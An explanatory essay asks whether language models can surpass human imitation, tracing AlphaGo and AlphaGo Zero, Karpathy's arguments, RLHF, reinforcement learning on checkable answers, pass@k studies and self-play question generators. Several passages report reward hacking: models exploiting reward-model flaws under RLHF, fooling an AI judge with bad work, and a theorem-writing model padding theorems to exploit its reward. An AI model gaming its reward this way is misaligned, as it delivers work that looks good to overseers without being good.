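# The AlphaGo analogy: can language models improve beyond imitating people?

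## What AlphaGo did and the argument drawn from it

The AlphaGo analogy is an argument about whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can become better than the people whose writing they learn from. AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go. Google's AI company DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves of strong human players, then had it improve by playing against itself. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In the talk *Intro to Large Language Models*, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy (2023) asked what the equivalent of this self-play would be for language. He had no general answer.

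AlphaGo's rapid rise also contributed to a 2017 debate about how suddenly AI might overtake people. In 2025, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argued more broadly for machines that learn from experience. All of these arguments depend on details of how the Go programs worked.

### AlphaGo in 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can work through every continuation. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reduce the search. Some selected the few moves worth considering, and one evaluated a position without playing the game to its end.

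The AlphaGo team started by training a policy network to imitate human players. A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, here each legal move. The team trained the network on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, adjusting it each time to make the human's move more probable. This is *imitation learning*, in which the target is whatever the person did, good or bad. On positions held back from training, the network predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from other research groups.

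The team then used *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. They copied the imitating network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself (*self-play*). The *reward*, or score for an attempt, was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only at the end of the game. If *z* is that final result, each update moved the network's weights in proportion to *z* times the gradient of log *p*(*a*|*s*), where *p*(*a*|*s*) is the probability the network had given to move *a* in position *s*. This made every move from a won game a little more likely and every move from a lost game a little less likely. It assigns credit crudely, since a good move in a lost game is treated as a mistake, but the errors tend to average out over enough games. The new policy beat the purely imitating one in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi,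 the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead, while Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network that had learned only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The third component was a *value network*, which estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game look almost the same and share one outcome. DeepMind fixed this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

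During play, AlphaGo combined these parts using *tree search*, which simulated many lines of play from the current position. At each step it chose the move with the highest sum of two terms: the average result of earlier simulations through that move, and a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the probability the policy gave the move and *N* is the number of times the search had already tried it. The bonus favoured moves with a high probability under the policy, and it shrank as the search tried them more often. At the end of each line, the program averaged the value network's estimate of the position with the result of a fast, rough playout to the end of the game. After all the simulations, it played the move it had tried most often.

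This program, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go software. In October 2015, a larger version running on many machines beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none.

### AlphaGo Zero

A year and a half after the Lee Sedol match, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). It began with random weights and therefore played random moves at first. A single network produced the move probabilities and predicted the winner. In every position, the program ran a tree search guided by the network, and the search usually found better moves than the network alone. The program played those moves against itself to the end of the game. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and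 its predictions closer to the actual result. As the network improved, so did the search, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with roughly 0.4 seconds of computing per move. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had taken months to train. After 72 hours it played that version under match conditions and won 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and produced about 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

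Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four:

| Program | Learned from human games? | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 5–0 against Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes, as a starting point | 60–0 online against top professionals, 2017 | 4,858 |
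| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, 2017 | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | No | – | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero did have some help. It had the rules of Go, which let it simulate any continuation perfectly and score any finished game.

### Karpathy's argument

Laid out as premises, Karpathy's passage on self-improvement runs roughly like this:

1. A system that only imitates people can at best become as good as the people it imitates.
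2. AlphaGo got past that limit because Go has a cheap, automatic and reliable reward: somebody wins, and a few lines of code can tell who.
3. Developers have so far taken language models only through the imitation stage.
4. Language in general has no such reward, although some narrow domains may have one.

The conclusion is only that language models might improve themselves in narrow domains where a program can verify success. Whether they can do so in general is an open question. The argument does not cover how fast or how far such improvement would go.

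The second premise is the easiest to accept, but it depends heavily on the reward taking little effort to produce. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in its short training run without anyone having to look at them. If the reward had required even a minute of an expert's time per game, the run would have been impossible.

"First imitate, then surpass" is a fair description of the 2016 program, but the rating curve that usually accompanies the story comes from AlphaGo Zero, which skipped imitation. Silver and Hassabis (2017) published the chart in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*. The curve climbs for 40 days, passing dashed lines that mark the levels of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master. It starts from random play, so the 40 days include the time the program took to reach human level. The smaller run had overtaken AlphaGo Lee within a day and a half.

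AlphaGo Zero learned Go without first imitating human players. This was possible because even when two players place stones at random, one of them wins, so there is a reward to learn from in the first game. But random strings of letters almost never form a correct proof or a working program, and a learner that never succeeds gets no signal about what to do differently. A language model therefore needs to imitate people first, which makes the original AlphaGo a better model for it than AlphaGo Zero, even though the original was the weaker player.

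Even the older program did not simply replace imitation with self-play. It guided its search with the policy trained to imitate people, although the self-play policy was stronger. Silver and colleagues found that the search worked better that way, presumably, they wrote, because people consider a varied set of promising moves while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A search needs candidates to compare, and a policy that concentrates on one move supplies few. The self-play policy still helped indirectly, since a value network trained on its games did better than one derived from the imitating policy. The essay *Planning in LLMs* compares the self-play policy's loss of variety to the way some language models settle into repetitive answers after training on human feedback.

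The four premises also leave out search. AlphaGo looked ahead during each game, and much of its superhuman strength came from this, in addition to what its network had learned. The final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search but 3,055 without it, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui.

### Can an imitator beat its teachers?

The first premise sounds obvious, and AlphaGo's builders believed something close to it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, Silver recalled thinking as a doctoral student that a Go program would not get beyond human level just by mimicking how humans play. The AlphaGo Zero experiments gave this some support. Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games, and the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours, even though the human-trained network remained better at predicting human moves.

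Still, the premise is false as stated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next character in transcripts of chess games from the website Lichess. The training included no view of the board and no reward for winning. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three strengths.

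The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, higher than any player they had learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 showed no such gain.

The explanation depends on how the program picks a move from the model's probabilities, which a setting called *temperature* controls. At temperature 1, the program plays each move with the probability the model assigns to it. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% split evenly among six blunders, 10% each. At temperature 1, a model that imitates these players blunders 60% of the time, as they do. Near temperature 0, it almost always finds the best move, because that move is more common than any single blunder. Choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the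 players the model learned from, and it filters out errors that they don't share.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that something like this is needed to outperform the experts. In their idealised setting, each of *k* experts is equally likely to have produced any given example, and a perfectly trained imitator reproduces the average of their behaviour. Its expected reward is therefore the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the best expert's. So the first premise holds in this setting for an imitator that samples exactly as it has learned. It fails at lower temperatures if the most popular answers are good enough. It can also fail, in a way that matters more for language, when each expert is competent in one area and guesses elsewhere. A low-temperature imitator can then combine their strengths and beat all of them overall, for example by drawing on what it learned from doctors for medicine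 and from lawyers for law.

Lowering the temperature raised the chess model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but the gain was concentrated, exceeding five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders. The authors suggest that the model trained on players rated up to 1500 failed to improve because its data was not varied enough, and they measured less variety in that group's moves than in those of the weaker groups. In their account, a player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but the gap between a 1500 player and a 2000 player is not just random mistakes. This remains a hypothesis based on only three models.

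Voting can only select among moves that people already make, so a limit remains. If the 60% in the example above had all fallen into the same trap, the low-temperature model would fall into it every time. Zhang and colleagues say explicitly that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond any human expert. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, came to prefer corner sequences that were previously unknown. A defensible version of the premise is that a model trained by imitation is limited to the best of what the people it imitates collectively know, without their individual mistakes. For a model trained on much of the written record, that limit is well above any one person. But the chess results suggest that a model may improve least on the people it imitates when they are already good, and the argument requires only that some limit exists.

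### Why human feedback is not the missing step

The third premise has an apparent problem, because by 2023 developers were already using reinforcement learning on chatbots, which might seem to be the counterpart of self-play. In this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), human raters compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

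In an August 2024 post titled *RLHF is just barely RL*, Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF. People would look at two Go boards and choose the one they liked better. Perhaps 100,000 of these comparisons would be used to train a reward model to predict the raters' "vibe check", and the Go program would then be trained to reach boards that the reward model scored highly. He thought this would not have worked nearly as well as training on wins. The Decoder summarised the objection as being that the vibes could be misleading, since a position can please the raters and still be losing.

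The real AlphaGo also used a network to score positions, but this value network learned from the results of games, so further games could reveal its errors. The imagined reward model learns from opinions about boards, and its training never checks those opinions against who won. The reward therefore reintroduces the limit that imitation places on the policy.

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so a model trained on their preferences may well end up better than one trained only on their demonstrations. But in passages of the post that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Karpathy observed that developers cannot run RLHF for long, because the model soon learns to produce answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. AlphaGo Zero did not have this problem during its 40-day run. The rules of Go determined who won, so it could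 score a win only by winning the game, and more training made it a better player.

Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly demonstrated real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. As an example of the difficulty, he said it is hard to define an objective reward for summarizing an article. Mathematics and programming are easier because a program can often check the result. Within months, models such as DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning could work in those fields.

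## Reinforcement learning on answers that can be checked

DeepSeek-R1's training requires a large collection of problems and a program that checks the answers. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call the result of such a check a *verifiable reward*, and it guides the language model's training as wins and losses under the rules of Go guided AlphaGo's.

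### How the training works

The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. They differ because it picks each *token*, a word or part of a word, at random according to the probabilities it has learned. The checking program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a 0. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on how the other attempts at that problem turned out. DeepSeek used an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which computes an *advantage*, A, for every attempt:

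A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 2 of 8 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update moves the model's weights in proportion to the advantage times the gradient of the attempt's log-probability. This pushes up the probability of every token in a correct attempt and pushes down the probability of every token in a wrong one. Other terms in the formula limit how much the model changes at once. A correct attempt counts for more on a problem the model rarely solves. Its advantage would be +2.65 if only 1 of the 8 attempts were correct, compared with +0.38 if 7 were correct.

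AlphaGo's self-play training used much the same update. The main addition here is the comparison with the group, which adjusts for the problem's difficulty.

The model learns nothing from that comparison when all 8 attempts fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is therefore zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often on the hardest problems, where the model has the most to learn. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, 8 attempts will include at least one success only 7.7% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸).

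The method therefore depends on a starting model that already gives correct answers some of the time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Eric Jang* (2026), gives the example of an untrained model trying to finish the phrase "The sky is". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would need about 100,000 guesses to produce "blue" and earn its first reward. Imitation training would give it the right word directly.

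### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, that comes closest to a clean test of Karpathy's question. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the results in January 2025, and *Nature* published them that September. The team started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, a *base model*, or language model trained only to predict text. They skipped the usual next stage, training on worked solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model explored. They rewarded the model for correct final answers and for setting out its reasoning and answer in a required format, but not for the content of the reasoning.

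The team tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised this to 86.7%. Both 77.9% and 86.7% are far above the average for human competitors. The model's answers also grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this or directly rewarded it for doing so.

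The amount of practice was similar to AlphaGo Zero's. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes 10,400 training steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step. That is about 5.3 million attempts, compared with the 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first run.

The name DeepSeek-R1-Zero also recalls AlphaGo Zero, but the two systems are only partly alike. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero began with a model that had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. Only the second stage of its training used no human demonstrations.

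DeepSeek-R1-Zero also improved mainly on tasks where a program could check the answers. Its writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark meant to reflect users' preferences. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.6%, after further training that included ordinary writing tasks and a reward model for human-style preferences. DeepSeek used that preference reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model could start to exploit it. Karpathy had described the same problem with RLHF. In the same project, the verifiable reward kept working for more than 10,000 steps.

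Karpathy himself drew the analogy to AlphaGo in February 2025, in the talk *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. He compared the stages of training to the parts of a school textbook. A base model learns from the exposition, imitating experts is like studying the worked examples, and reinforcement learning is like doing the practice problems, where the student sees only the final answer. He then showed DeepMind's chart of two Go programs, in which the one trained to imitate people levels off and the one trained by reinforcement learning passes Lee Sedol. He thought language models were "only starting to kind of see hints" of the second curve.

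Karpathy was thinking of a hint something like move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee, a winning move that AlphaGo estimated a human player would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making. He did not know what the equivalent would be in reasoning, but suggested that it might be an analogy no person would draw, or even a private language better suited to thinking than English. Finding it would take a very large and varied set of practice problems, and he said that much current research was going into writing them.

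By 2026 the method was a standard part of training. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) a key approach to improving reasoning. The method's basic form had changed little. In May 2026 Eric Jang, a former Google robotics researcher who had spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, told Patel that current training still treats a whole answer as one action with one reward.

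### One result for thousands of tokens

The biggest difference from AlphaGo Zero is that a language model may generate thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether its final answer was right. AlphaGo Zero's search gave the network a correction for every move, regardless of who won the game.

Jang illustrated the problem with two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because it found one better move by chance in a single game. Suppose a developer then trains it to repeat the winners' moves. Of the 30,000 moves played, only one contains something new, and the rest teach the program to play as it already does. Ideally, training would ignore the rest, but the developer can't tell from the results which move made the difference. According to Jang, the method can still work, because the useful signal can emerge from the noise over millions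 of games.

Researchers call this the *credit assignment* problem. The usual remedy is to estimate how well the player would do on average from the same position and subtract that from the actual result, so that only better-than-expected moves get positive credit. GRPO's group mean is a crude version of this estimate. It adjusts for the problem's difficulty, but every token in an attempt still gets the same score.

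In an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw". A model might go down several wrong paths before it reaches the right answer, and training then encourages the wrong paths along with the right ones. A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had helped. Karpathy called reinforcement learning "terrible", but said that everything before it was much worse and that it can find solutions people might never have thought of.

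Rewarding each step would be an obvious improvement, but steps are hard to score reliably. A program that can compare two final answers usually can't evaluate a half-finished argument, and Karpathy warned that a model trained against an AI judge soon learns to produce bad work that the judge scores highly.

AlphaGo's search is poorly suited to language because its rule for choosing moves relies on counts of how often the search has tried each one. In Go there are at most a few hundred moves to choose from, so the search returns to the good ones many times and the counts become informative. Language offers so many possible continuations that a search would almost never sample the same line of thought twice, so the counts would stay close to zero and give little guidance on where to look next. Jang also worried that the rule would favour thoughts that are obviously correct but don't help to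 solve the problem.

The other obstacle is evaluation. AlphaGo used a value network to evaluate unfinished games, but it is much harder to train a network to estimate whether a half-finished proof will succeed.

Jang still did not rule out search. Mathematics has some of the structure that search needs, since a mathematician can back up from a dead end and compare several routes, but Jang thought a business negotiation looked less like a tree. Language models do something similar within a single answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to write "wait" and reconsider an earlier step, and it wrote more on harder problems. This is loosely comparable to AlphaGo's thinking time, but the model explores alternatives one after another in text, without visit counts or a value network to guide it.

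### Does the training add ability?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned to solve problems the base model could not, or that it mostly became more reliable on problems the base model could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish between these explanations using *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After training, it always solves the first and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model has the higher average score, 50% to 26%. With 100 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem at least once and has an 87% chance of solving the second, so it leads by 93% to 50%. The base model is ahead with four or more attempts per problem. Training has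 made the model more useful to anyone who wants one good answer, but the model can no longer solve the second problem.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family. They tested mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts, *k*, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

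In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the loss after that. Given up to 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, a trained Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 at least once. The base model solved the same 19 and four more.

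With so many attempts, a model might reach some answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved, after removing those that were easy to guess. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one attempt contained a valid solution. The programming results also suggest that the base model's success isn't just luck, because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

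They attribute the limit to the base model. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model can explore only by writing the kind of text its base model would write, because very different text is usually nonsense and earns no reward.

Unlike reinforcement learning, imitation raised pass@k above the base model's at every value of *k* that Yue and colleagues tested. They used a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. So for these small models, the two training stages had the opposite roles from those in AlphaGo, because copying a stronger model added new solutions while reinforcement learning made existing ones reliable.

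#### The replies

Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change the result. In May 2025, Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model could not. Longer training can't be enough by itself, though, because in the Omni-MATH experiment more training lowered pass@256.

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for that decline. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems, giving it 8 attempts at each. If one of the 8 succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around 1 in 8, and it is almost certain to solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries, which can hurt it on other problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder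 benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Despite the overall decline, ordinary training made solvable some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Training only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO would learn nothing from those problems, but here each failed attempt received a reward of −1 with no group mean subtracted, so the model moved away from approaches that did not work.

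A refined version of this method raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems on a 30-problem exam. On three larger benchmarks, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a point. Still, it avoided the losses of ordinary training, which cut pass@256 on OlympiadBench, one of those three benchmarks, from 78.5% to 68.7%.

Cai and colleagues got a larger improvement by combining reinforcement learning with solutions from a teacher. They tested five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. In their alternative, they used 256 attempts per problem to find those at the edge of the model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning.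 After three of these cycles, average pass@256 was 9.8 points above that of the base models. The gain didn't come from reinforcement learning alone, since the teacher supplied the first successes, but a few dozen examples were enough for the models to start making progress on problems where they had been stuck.

#### When reliability becomes a new ability

The dispute rests on a distinction between making a model more reliable and giving it new abilities. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that on long problems, greater reliability can produce new abilities. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, each of which must be right, and the model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the solution about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success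 rate per step to 99%, the model will solve the long problem 37% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step.

This also weakens the contrast with Go. A program that plays at random gives some probability to every legal move, so with enough games it would play any of AlphaGo Zero's wins, but nobody would say it has AlphaGo Zero's ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would likewise produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. Whether the base model can ever produce a solution therefore matters less than whether it can do so in a practical number of attempts.

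There is some evidence that the change inside the model is shallow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which answers a model gave but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors mostly unchanged. A shallow change could still produce large gains on long problems, which need only more reliable steps.

The experiments with pass@k all used models far smaller than those of the leading companies, and Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to larger models or more varied training. Still, the experiments make it hard to claim that reinforcement learning on checkable answers automatically turns a model that imitates people into something like AlphaGo Zero. A small model trained with a standard recipe on a fixed set of problems mostly gets better at what it could already do sometimes. Yue and colleagues suspect that part of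 the problem is that the model writes one answer, receives one score and never gets to act on the result. They suggest letting models interact with an environment over many steps and learn from what happens, which Silver and Sutton had proposed that same month.

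## Learning from experience: Silver and Sutton's case and the evidence

In April 2025, Silver and Sutton predicted in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems would soon learn mostly from their own interaction with the world, and that this would make them superhuman in many fields. Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at his own company, Ineffable Intelligence.

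### The argument

Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have used, or soon will use, most of the human data that could improve a strong model in mathematics, programming and science. They add that progress from imitation alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they cite no measurements. Human writing also can't contain theorems that nobody has discovered, however much of it there is.

Silver and Sutton argue that a learner soon outgrows any fixed method of generating data with a model, so the data has to improve as the learner does. In Go, self-play made this happen automatically, because AlphaGo Zero played against itself and its opponent improved whenever it did. Outside games, Silver and Sutton propose to get the same effect from *agents*, systems that act in an environment, observe what happens and learn from it. A more capable agent can attempt more, which gives it more to learn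 from.

They also object to using human judgement as a reward. If an expert rates a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent can't earn credit for a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. Silver and Sutton call this kind of rating *prejudgement* and say it limits how well the agent can perform. A *grounded reward* comes from the consequences of the action. People can still provide one. An expert who reads a cake recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it, whereas someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted is supplying a grounded reward.

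The agents Silver and Sutton have in mind would differ from a 2025 chatbot in four ways. Each would have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot carries little over from one conversation to the next. A health assistant, for example, could follow a user's sleep for a year and revise its advice. Agents would also act through more than conversation, for instance by running code or controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their rewards would be grounded in what happens in their environment. Finally, they would reason in whatever way worked best, even if no person thinks that way. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained to imitate how people thought 1,000 years ago might have explained physical problems in theistic terms, and that people got past such ideas by running experiments.

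To plan ahead, such an agent would need a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions. AlphaGo did not need to learn one, because the rules of Go gave it perfect predictions.

No single measurement covers everything that users want, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward with two levels. A neural network would combine signals from the environment according to the user's goal. For the goal "improve my fitness", a very simple version might be:

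reward = *w*₁ × heart-rate score + *w*₂ × hours of sleep + *w*₃ × steps taken

The agent learns to increase this reward at the lower level, while the user's feedback adjusts the weights at the upper level. If the user complains of exhaustion, for example, *w*₃ might fall and *w*₂ rise. A small amount of feedback would then direct a large amount of learning.

### Where new problems come from

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers usually relies on a fixed set of problems, which can become too easy for the model as it improves. With GRPO, the model learns nothing from a problem when its attempts all succeed or all fail.

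Silver and Sutton's main example of a system that kept finding new data is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of the three problems it solved.

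*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, November 2025) describes the system, which closely follows AlphaGo's design. A network suggests the next step in a proof and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to decide what to explore. Unlike the moves in Go, the possible steps are endless, so the program samples a limited number of candidates, with more along critical paths. Search is easier in Lean than in ordinary prose because Lean computes exactly what remains to be proved after each step.

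Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so AlphaGo Zero could reach all other positions through play. AlphaProof could not get its problems this way, because no single theorem leads to the rest of mathematics. DeepMind therefore had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, since AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statement and Lean would check the attempt.

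The 1,000-to-1 ratio of machine proofs to human ones thus understates what people contributed. People wrote the original million problems, and the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text before it proved anything. AlphaProof found its own proofs, but mostly for problems derived from human ones.

On the hardest problems, the system came closer to making its own curriculum. It generated many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on those. This raised the share it solved of a collection of past Olympiad problems from 43.7% to 58.3%, although each problem took the equivalent of 500 days on one of Google's AI chips.

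#### Models that write their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used no human-written problems in the reinforcement learning stage. One language model both wrote programming puzzles and solved them. Each puzzle involved a program, an input and an output, and the model had to work out one of the three from the other two. Running the code showed whether the answer was right.

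If the solver succeeded on a fraction *s* of its attempts, the model received a reward of 1 − *s* for writing the puzzle, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeded. For example, a puzzle solved once in eight attempts earned 0.875. As the solver improved, the model had to write harder puzzles to get the same reward, much as an opponent in self-play gets stronger.

Two models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on mathematics benchmarks, although they had practised only on code. Zhao and colleagues also report an average lead of 1.8 points over earlier models that had used human-written problems. As with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the "zero" refers only to this stage of training.

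In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the code as well. A model called the Challenger wrote mathematics questions, and a Solver answered each one ten times. They treated the Solver's most common answer as correct during training. The Challenger received the highest reward when half of the answers matched the most common one, which was meant to indicate that the question was at the edge of the Solver's ability.

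Over three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points on mathematics benchmarks, but its performance dropped sharply in the fourth. The questions had become harder, and the majority answer was right less often. Using GPT-4o as the reference, Huang and colleagues found that the share of correct majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Wrong answers can't fully explain the drop in performance, though. In a separate check using Gemini, the smallest model began to decline when about 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving at 49%.

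The questions also got worse. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 of R-Zero's questions from each round and found that the share that were valid fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter made this worse, and only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. The filter keeps questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, but a missing condition can also cause inconsistent answers, so the filter can keep flawed questions along with hard ones.

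The questions were also repetitive, with three types making up 59.5% of a fifth-round sample. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy described a similar problem with training models on their own writing. Each answer looks fine, but the answers as a group vary very little. He said ChatGPT has only about three jokes.

After ten rounds of R-Zero, the model in Li and colleagues' experiment scored 11.57 points below the base model it had started from. Their alternative, R-Quest, rejects invalid questions and penalises repeated ones. The model trained with R-Quest finished 5.75 points above the base model and scored highest in the tenth round. However, R-Quest relied on a stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, to label the examples used to train the solver to spot invalid questions.

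Even a perfect check on the answers doesn't guarantee useful problems. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, used Lean to check every proof, but the model writing the theorems still learned to exploit its reward by making them needlessly complicated. Eventually more than 80% had conclusions with alternatives joined by "or", and solving them helped little with the problems the researchers cared about. The researchers added a third role, a Guide, which scored each new theorem for clarity and relevance to an unsolved target.

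With the Guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of about 3,300 target problems than a 671-billion-parameter model given four attempts at each. This comparison favors the smaller model, which had trained on those same problems over 200 rounds. A fairer comparison is with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same model, and the researchers estimate that self-play would eventually solve about 7% more problems than that method.

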